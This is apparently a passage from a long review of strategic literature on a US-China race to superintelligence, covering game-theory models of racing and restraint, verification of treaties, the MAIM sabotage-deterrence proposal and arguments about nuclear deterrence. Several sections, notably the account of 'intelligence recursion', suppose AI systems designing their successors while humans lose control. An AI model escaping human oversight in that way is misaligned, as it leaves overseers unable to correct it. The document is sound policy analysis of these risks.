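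They don't expect promises to do this. A public promise works because breaking it damages a state's reputation, and no loss of reputation compares with a threat to a state's survival. Inspections give each side evidence about what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that two governments could trust each other simply by showing that they are rational. That doesn't follow from their own game, in which racing is also rational for a country that expects the other to race. Each government would still need to know what the other expects.

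### RAND's model, in which somebody always builds AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, seem from their title to reach the opposite conclusion. In fact their model can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The result depends on four quantities:

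- *A* is the value of building AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country still comes first when the other is hasty. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them is hasty. It covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

A country that speeds up while the other stays careful raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, which gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

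Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. A country that speeds up alone then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what a country can expect when the shared harm from haste is 10 and when it is 40.

| | Cost of haste is 10 | Cost of haste is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Both are hasty | 50 | 20 |
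| This country alone is hasty | 74 | 44 |
| This country alone is careful | 26 | −4 |

When the loss is 10, a country does better by rushing, whatever the other country does. When the loss is 40, it does best to be careful if the other country is careful and to rush if the other rushes.

Even then, restraint can be rational for both countries and still be fragile, because it depends on a good deal of trust. In this model, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back equals the gain from speeding up alone divided by the loss from haste, here 24/40, or 60%. The loss would have to reach 216 for confidence of 1/9 to be enough.

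The two models differ on whether somebody will certainly build AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will, so joint restraint only slows the contest, and each country still has an even chance of losing it. In Katzke and Futerman's model, joint restraint means that nobody builds ASI, so neither country has to fear domination by the other. This kind of restraint is much more attractive to a government that fears losing more than it wants to win. It is also harder to arrange, because a country that agrees to go slowly can keep its labs working, but one that agrees not to build ASI has to stop them at some point.

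Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same harms and benefits, which they list as a limit of their model. If Washington instead puts the harm from haste at 10 and Beijing puts it at 40, Washington speeds up regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing's best response is to speed up too. Restraint is stable only if both governments believe in the danger, so evidence that persuades just one of them achieves little.

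The game then runs for many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. What countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime can offset the temptation to race. If the cost of haste is 10 and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, joint care is stable only if it earns at least 14 more per round than racing alone does. If the chance is 10%, a difference of about 1.6 is enough.

The two countries can also agree that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. If AGI is distant enough, this threat keeps both careful as long as they gain more in the meantime when both are careful than when both race. The belief that AGI is near, one of the main reasons for racing, therefore also makes restraint harder to sustain.

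Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

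### How likely disaster has to be

In these models, restraint depends on how dangerous a race would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, expresses this as a formula. In the essay's model, a country that builds ASI either controls it and wins, or loses control and brings disaster on everyone. If both countries pause, nothing changes. Racing against a country that has paused is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm of disaster.

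If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50% chance of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the two countries face a trust dilemma. According to the paper, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible in principle.

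The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, which is a useful reply to the argument that a Chinese victory would be so terrible that America has no choice but to race. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust each side needs. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, each side needs 44% confidence that the other has paused before pausing makes sense. If losing is as bad as disaster, it needs 80%. A government that talks constantly about the horror of defeat therefore makes the trust dilemma harder to solve, even though that horror doesn't make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

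One reader of the essay objected that leaders don't weigh these outcomes on behalf of humanity. The reader argued that an ageing politician who expects ASI to cure ageing might value winning, and winning soon, far more than the model assumes. The author replied that few government officials think about that yet, although the heads of AI companies might.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

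If the contest is a trust dilemma, an agreement depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman begin with the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn secrets that would help in a war, so a country may prefer an arms race to letting them in.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to recognise and it has not spread far.

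Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think the development of ASI would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and chips that inspectors could identify. ASI also doesn't exist yet, so it can't have spread through the economy. Countries could protect their secrets by training models in separate buildings from the ones that run military AI. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could catch what satellites missed.

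Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about AI. They place it in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely connected. Inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to control because it has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe.

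The two views are compatible if inspectors can separate work on ASI from other AI development, but that is difficult. Even if ASI has not spread through the economy, the general-purpose systems that lead up to it have. Katzke and Futerman want their treaty to cover the most advanced of these systems, which companies also sell to the public. An inspector who found a huge training run could not easily tell whether it would produce a commercial product or a step towards ASI. The treaty could limit the size of training runs, but a limit low enough to prevent ASI might also stop commercial products, and companies and their customers would resist it.

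Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks that inspectors can check, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products, subsidise compliance and keep companies that didn't join out of valuable markets.

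A cartel like this could ease the security dilemma by reassuring Beijing that an American hospital's AI was not a weapon. But it would not stop anyone from building ASI, since a company could label all its military systems correctly and still train a superintelligence in a civilian lab. Katzke and Futerman's goal would still require limits on the most advanced models.

Their claim that verification need not be perfect is more convincing. Suppose Washington sees an even chance that Beijing is cheating, and inspectors would find a secret project four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, Washington's confidence that Beijing is honest rises from 50% to 83%. That is enough for cooperation in every trust dilemma described above, including the one that requires 80%. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country would want to cheat even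 if it were sure its rival was honest.

Inspectors also have to find a secret project early enough for the other country to respond, and that becomes harder as training becomes cheaper. Katzke and Futerman concede that their plan would work less well if companies could spread training across many small sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Rendall and colleagues think such algorithmic gains are likely in the long run, and expect people will eventually be able to build ASI on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement that relies on watching large data centres could gain time but could not last indefinitely.

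The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that states should be willing to enforce a ban by bombing data centres that break it. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting the race might be enough, at least between rational governments that understood the danger. They see political will as a bigger obstacle than technology, and Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow down supports that view.

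### Arguments that don't need a decisive advantage

An advocate of racing could escape the internal critique by giving up its main premise, that ASI would bring a decisive advantage. If the benefits were large but not decisive, China would have less reason to attack. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's "Against racing to AGI" (2025) makes this reply less attractive by questioning how long the benefits would last. Rendall and colleagues, who include both men, cite it for the view that spies could make any lead short-lived. In the RAND model, theft narrows the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If theft raised the value of second place from 20 to 60 in the example above, the gain from one side speeding up alone would fall from 24 to 12, and a cost of 15 would be enough to make restraint stable.

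They also cite the earlier paper for a problem that would remain even if America won the race. If American engineers aligned their AI with their own aims, it still might not stay aligned while competing with powerful systems that were not. Others could build such unsafe systems even after America had built a safe one.

Rendall and colleagues emphasise that the United States could lose the race, a risk that advocates of racing tend to pass over. If American policy drew China into a contest that it would not otherwise have entered, and China then won, Washington would have brought about the outcome it wanted to prevent. The argument assumes only that China's effort depends partly on what Americans do, not that Chinese leaders are peaceful.

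They also show how much the two-player games above leave out, since those models assume that both sides know which game they are playing. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. The two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and a secret cyberattack could leave one of them weaker than it realises.

The race also has more than two participants. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Katzke and Futerman can reply that only a few rich states could afford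 to build ASI at first, which makes an agreement between Washington and Beijing more valuable. That reply will weaken if the hardware becomes widely available.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would hold, so they put more hope in safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington could likewise publish methods for controlling AI without waiting for a treaty or inspectors. This would reverse the curse, because one country that solved the problem could make all the others safer.

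This proposal requires less of both governments than a ban does, but in the RAND model it has a drawback. Shared safety methods reduce the harm from haste, and the prospect of that harm keeps restraint stable. In the earlier example, if better methods cut the harm from 40 to 20, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries already racing would get 40 each instead of 20, but two that had been holding back would be tempted to race and could fall from 60 each to 40. Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly worthwhile if the race is already under way or the two countries cannot reach an agreement.

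## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Besides racing or signing a treaty, a government that fears a rival's AI can threaten to disable the rival's project. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a national strategy around this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

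Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a bid for superintelligence would invite attack, but they want governments to make that danger explicit to deter anyone from trying.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well, and even its allies would be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Other powers would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, and they could do so because the most advanced AI depends on huge, conspicuous data centres and most labs have weak security.

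Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Thousands of AI systems might design their own successors around the clock while a handful of people tried to follow their work. This could cause the fast takeoff that the case for racing assumes, and people would be most likely to lose control while it was under way.

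The threatened responses range from covert interference, through open cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would start with the mildest response and escalate only if the rival continued, which would give the rival several chances to stop.

Hendrycks and his colleagues propose several measures to keep the threat stable:

- Governments tell each other which AI projects they would consider intolerable, and keep talking as the technology changes.
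- They build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that only a major attack could stop them.
- They accept inspections and other checks, so that nobody mistakes a data centre for consumer services for a bid for dominance.

The theory also applies to the United States. If Washington sought a monopoly on superintelligence, Beijing and Moscow would have the same reason to threaten sabotage as Washington would if Beijing sought one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the pursuit of total dominance could count as an act of war, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Rivals could tolerate a modest American lead in commercial models, but the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the USCC recommended in 2024 would be an obvious target.

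The strategy's two other parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, governments would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists tools for this, including technical barriers to misuse and security for computing power and model weights. Under competitiveness, the United States would use AI to strengthen itself. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises this part as making sure others don't reach superintelligence first.

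The threat of sabotage is hard to combine with security and competition. Washington would have to protect its model weights from terrorists while leaving its projects open enough for Chinese intelligence to watch and disrupt. It would also have to compete hard enough not to fall behind without appearing to aim for a monopoly.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
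|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it must carry out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How it sees a violation | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies and inspectors judge what a project can do |
| Whether the target can recover | Hardly, if at all | Often, by rebuilding or moving the work |

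The biggest difference between MAIM and Cold War deterrence is timing. An American president in the Cold War could wait until he was certain of a Soviet attack, because American submarines would survive it and could retaliate. A Chinese leader who relied on sabotage would have to act on a forecast, because an American superintelligence, once it appeared, might be able to prevent any response. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it "preemption". They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

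Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace to the attacker. The victim's weapons would survive it, retaliation would almost certainly succeed, and nuclear weapons don't launch themselves. Both sides understood all of this. They find that MAIM clearly fails four of the conditions (an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may fail the other three.

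Hendrycks and Khoja reject this test. They argue that MAD has worked even though its assumptions were often under strain, and that a threat to disable a project in advance doesn't require forces that can survive a first strike. They add that it doesn't require identifying the saboteur either, since a lab that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever is behind it.

They are right about surviving a first strike, but their point about attribution conflicts with their proposal to use early, limited interventions to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The warning works only if the rival knows who intervened and why, and doesn't mistake the intervention for an accident or a criminal attack. A government could explain itself privately, but that would mean admitting to the attack.

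Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, has a deeper objection to the analogy. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides always being ready to strike first.

### Whether governments could see the danger coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real bid, with disastrous consequences for itself. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes.

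Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come too suddenly for spies to report it. Labs spread their work over many sites, and at least a dozen American labs develop advanced models. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Each side also has an incentive to mislead the other about its progress.

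Arnold thinks the Chinese would have the easier task, because American labs are more open and less secure. If so, Washington would be more likely to misjudge Beijing than the reverse.

The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a secret bid for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was no bid. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real is only about 30%, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong more than twice as often as right.

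Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that their proposals would help, because governments under threat of sabotage would have reason to accept inspections. They also expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Fear and bad intelligence would exist without MAIM, but a government with plans and forces ready for sabotage could act on a false alarm more quickly than one without them. Better inspections would reduce this danger, but it is greatest before they exist, when the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade governments to accept them.

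### Where the line would be

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

1. Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The other side can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
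6. The threatened cost outweighs the gain.
7. The government under threat weighs costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the first three are MAIM's main weakness. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, a lab may be very close to superintelligence, so drawing the line there leaves almost no room for error. A lab could also approach that line in small steps. AI might write a tenth of a lab's code one year, half the next and nearly all the year after, with no single step that justified an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, since AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering.

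An earlier line, based on what models can do, also has problems. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on progress in one would restrict the other. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be, and they often make it much more capable after its main training.

Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular. States would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, they would have to threaten something other than a suspicious AI project, which is much closer to ordinary blackmail.

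Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable line and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, and expect governments to make the line clearer through talks and, if necessary, early sabotage.

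The power grid is a poor comparison, however. People may disagree about how bad a blackout must be to justify retaliation, but everyone would recognise a nationwide one as a disaster, and no company causes one as part of its normal business. AI companies, by contrast, openly automate research to make better products. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has crossed the line, as well as what would happen next.

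Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or very large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if drawing the line at recursion proves too late. This change would largely meet the objection, but like Katzke and Futerman's treaty, it could also rule out useful commercial systems.

### Whether delay is enough

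Sabotage can fail, and its effects may not last. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a determined state could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or protect new sites better. Abecassis adds that developers keep earlier versions of their models and can resume work from them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

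In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he had not seen an exercise in which it ended AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players who risk nothing may behave differently from governments.

In an essay to which Hendrycks and Khoja reply, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised the related problem that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project. If the state carries on and is sabotaged, it loses only the project, which it would also have lost by giving it up.

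The more severely rivals can punish a failed attempt at superintelligence, the less reliably they need to stop one. Suppose a monopoly on superintelligence is worth 200 to a government and an attempt costs 10. Without any punishment for failure, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%, so rivals would have to be able to stop it 95% of the time. With a punishment of 100, they would need to stop it only about 63% of the time, and with a punishment of 1,000, about 16%.

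Unreliable sabotage therefore pushes governments towards harsher threats. Abecassis predicts that they will shift from denial to punishment, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and considers punishment much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that wanted superintelligence whatever the consequences. Such a state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow the project down. If the state still refused to negotiate after several warnings, its rivals would know it was determined and could plan accordingly.

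Delay also matters more than it first appears, because rivals fear the gap between the two sides. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China was about six months behind, so a six-month setback to the United States would have closed the gap. Theft could do the same, and a comment beneath their essay calls it "arguably a type of maiming attack". Sabotage could therefore prevent a monopoly without stopping anyone's research, but both sides would still be racing and attacking each other. The objection doesn't refute the claim that sabotage can prevent dominance, but it still holds against the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep both sides from trying to achieve it.

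### Whether the threat would start the conflict it is meant to prevent

Mazarr restates the RAND essay's other objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. If both sides kept forces ready to attack, each would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

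Hendrycks and Khoja think far fewer targets would matter, because the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. The two sides are partly counting different things, since stopping one project might require attacks on a few sites, whereas crippling a country's whole AI industry would require hundreds. Stopping one project will also become harder if companies learn to spread training over many locations.

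A potential saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy as evidence that ambiguous threats work. If they are right, the policy would also deter China from sabotaging an American project, and MAIM would fail when an American race made it most necessary.

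Rehman and his colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. They say that the risk of escalation comes from superintelligence itself, and that norms will change as governments understand it; mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The moral point may be right, but it doesn't make the threat safer. A government that thinks its AI project is legitimate will treat an attack on it as aggression, whatever the attacker calls it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to MAIM because they think it would slow both sides down. But they warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to everything short of a military strike, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of one and would be dangerously unstable. For much the same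 reason, Hendrycks and his colleagues ask governments not to fortify their projects. A company with models worth billions of dollars and customers who expect security has strong reasons to ignore that request.

The risk of escalation is the most serious objection to MAIM because most attempts to fix its other problems increase that risk. Harsher threats make up for unreliable sabotage, and earlier attacks make up for poor warning, but both make war more likely.

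### Whether the prize is too large for any threat

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country that launches a nuclear attack is certain to be destroyed in return, so neither side gains by attacking. Some critics say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks this stability because superintelligence could be worth so much that even a small chance of getting it outweighs the harm from any sabotage.

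If the prize were unlimited, a government should choose whatever path gave it the best chance of a superintelligence it could control, and that might be a slow, joint one. If the prize is very large but finite, the best choice depends on the numbers, as in the calculation above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a joint moratorium on superintelligence can be in each superpower's own interest. Hendrycks and Khoja say they don't expect any state to pursue dominance whatever the consequences once it anticipates a strong response.

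A commentary published by the Lowy Institute argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of losing to the other. Each has a reason to release an unfinished system first, because a catastrophe would hit everyone but only the winner would gain supremacy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the mathematics. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

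(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 50%, and 910 when π is 10%. The greater the danger, the stronger the reason to wait, because a country that waits keeps the peace.

A race to AGI removes that reason. If a country waits while its rival builds AGI, it will be dominated if the rival succeeds, and both will be ruined if the rival loses control. Suppose the rival is certain to build AGI and the chance of ruin is 50% no matter who builds it. Waiting then leads to ruin half the time and defeat the other half, while racing carries the same risk of ruin but adds a chance of winning.

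The result changes if the country can stop its rival. If sabotage were reliable, MAIM would provide a way out of the suicide region, because the rival's success would no longer be certain. If sabotage were unreliable, the threat could speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a side that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack. A lab that expected sabotage would want to get through its vulnerable period quickly and in secret, which would leave less time for safety tests. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project slows it down, but this applies only to a state that chooses protection over speed.

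### How likely MAIM is, and the alternatives of 2026

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review, Delaney reduces the theory to three claims and gives his own estimate for each. He assumes that America leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
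| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the second claim already includes the delay, so the chance that Chinese action causes a delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that America also backs down. In the other 17% of cases, where China causes a delay but America doesn't back down, the two countries would be in a violent confrontation that neither had given up.

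These are one analyst's guesses, but they separate two claims that the original paper combined: a prediction that states will threaten each other's AI projects, and advice to welcome those threats and make them more stable. A person could accept the prediction and reject the advice, as much of the work from 2026 roughly does.

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. He would back the promise with good intelligence, continued investment so that America doesn't fall far behind, and above all resilience. AI facilities would be dispersed, protected and able to recover, so that nobody could hope to destroy them in a first strike. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". Frelinger and Mueller, also from RAND, draw a similar lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would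 make the AI industry more resilient to discourage conflict.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an American strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion by other states. The US government would prepare specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, in a largely classified plan, and publish a shorter, vaguer warning. The strategy would treat sabotage as an offence to be deterred, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to protect the balance of power.

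All three proposals reduce the temptation to attack American AI, but do little about the fear that motivates it. If Washington made its projects invulnerable and kept racing, Beijing would have no mild way left to stop them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how a leading state could convince rivals that it won't use powerful AI to dominate them. Delaney suggests that the AI's rules forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept such limits.

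A negotiated limit on AI would also need enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders may be unwilling to punish violations, but notes that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be willing to enforce the limit on others. The threat of sabotage is therefore more believable as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. Under an agreement, both sides would already have accepted a clear limit and inspections, which MAIM lacks at the start.

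Mazarr's alternative depends on his prediction that superintelligence will develop through many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others, so that no country ever gets the chance to seize total control. If he is right, threats of sabotage risk war for little benefit. But if a country could get that chance, his resilient data centres would protect the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter.

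## The case that no AI lead would be decisive

Advocates of racing, signing a treaty or threatening sabotage all fear that whoever builds superintelligence first could overpower everyone else. A fourth group of writers doubts this. They expect AI to make countries richer and weapons more dangerous, but they don't think being ahead would ever let one country win for good. If they are right, the United States would gain much less by reaching AGI first, and China could do much less harm if it got there first.

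The military argument is that nuclear weapons would still protect a country whose rival had better AI. The economic argument is that the country that invents a technology often gains less from it than the country that uses it most widely.

### Why nuclear weapons would still deter

The political scientist James Fearon makes the military argument in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to hold even for the most powerful AI.

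Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which usually wasn't possible before 1945. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Its own arsenal now makes an invasion too dangerous, and America has not been able to make it disarm despite having thousands more warheads.

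For this reason, Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not make a nuclear power safe to invade. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An American economy ten times the size of China's could buy far more tanks and drones, but Chinese leaders facing an invasion would have more at stake than the Americans, so they could bid higher.

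AGI would change this only if it gave its owner either the ability to destroy a rival's whole nuclear arsenal in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack.

A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nothing survives is about 13%. Raising the success rate per target to 99.9% raises that chance to about 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of retaliation.

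AGI might improve the odds of destroying another country's entire arsenal in a surprise attack, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate them. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so engineers would lack the new data that an air traffic system gives them every day. One wrong assumption about how submarines behave could cause dozens of the individual strikes to fail together.

The defender can also make the attack harder, even without AGI of its own:

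- Decoys force the attacker to sort real launchers from false ones. Fearon cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.
- A commander who chooses a route by tossing a coin in private gives an AI nothing to predict.
- Air-gapped command systems, which have no connection to outside networks, are much harder to hack. Officers can protect the remaining radio messages with random code tables on paper. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.
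- Submarines could patrol inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of foreign navies.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and their crews can program the targets before launch, so there is no signal to hijack. A government that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could use undersea drones or smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

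These remedies have dangers of their own. A missile that ignores all signals after launch cannot be recalled, and a bomb hidden in a foreign city might fall into the wrong hands. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would be costly and risky. Leaders may also fear a first strike even if it would fail.

Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with well-prepared nuclear forces, and only to their vital interests. Better drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stages of an attack on Taiwan. He expects such weapons to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground. Still, a Chinese lead could matter a great deal to Taiwan without threatening the survival of the United States.

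### Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would probably overcome such precautions. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also allows for entirely new inventions, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely.

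That suggestion is the least convincing, because even superhuman hacking can't affect a device with no computer in it. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, points out that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment. Missiles can also run on 1950s technology.

Aschenbrenner's broader point is harder to answer, because humans cannot list what a superintelligence might invent. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, including brainwashing a country's generals, he says, no defence is worth discussing, but racing would make little sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

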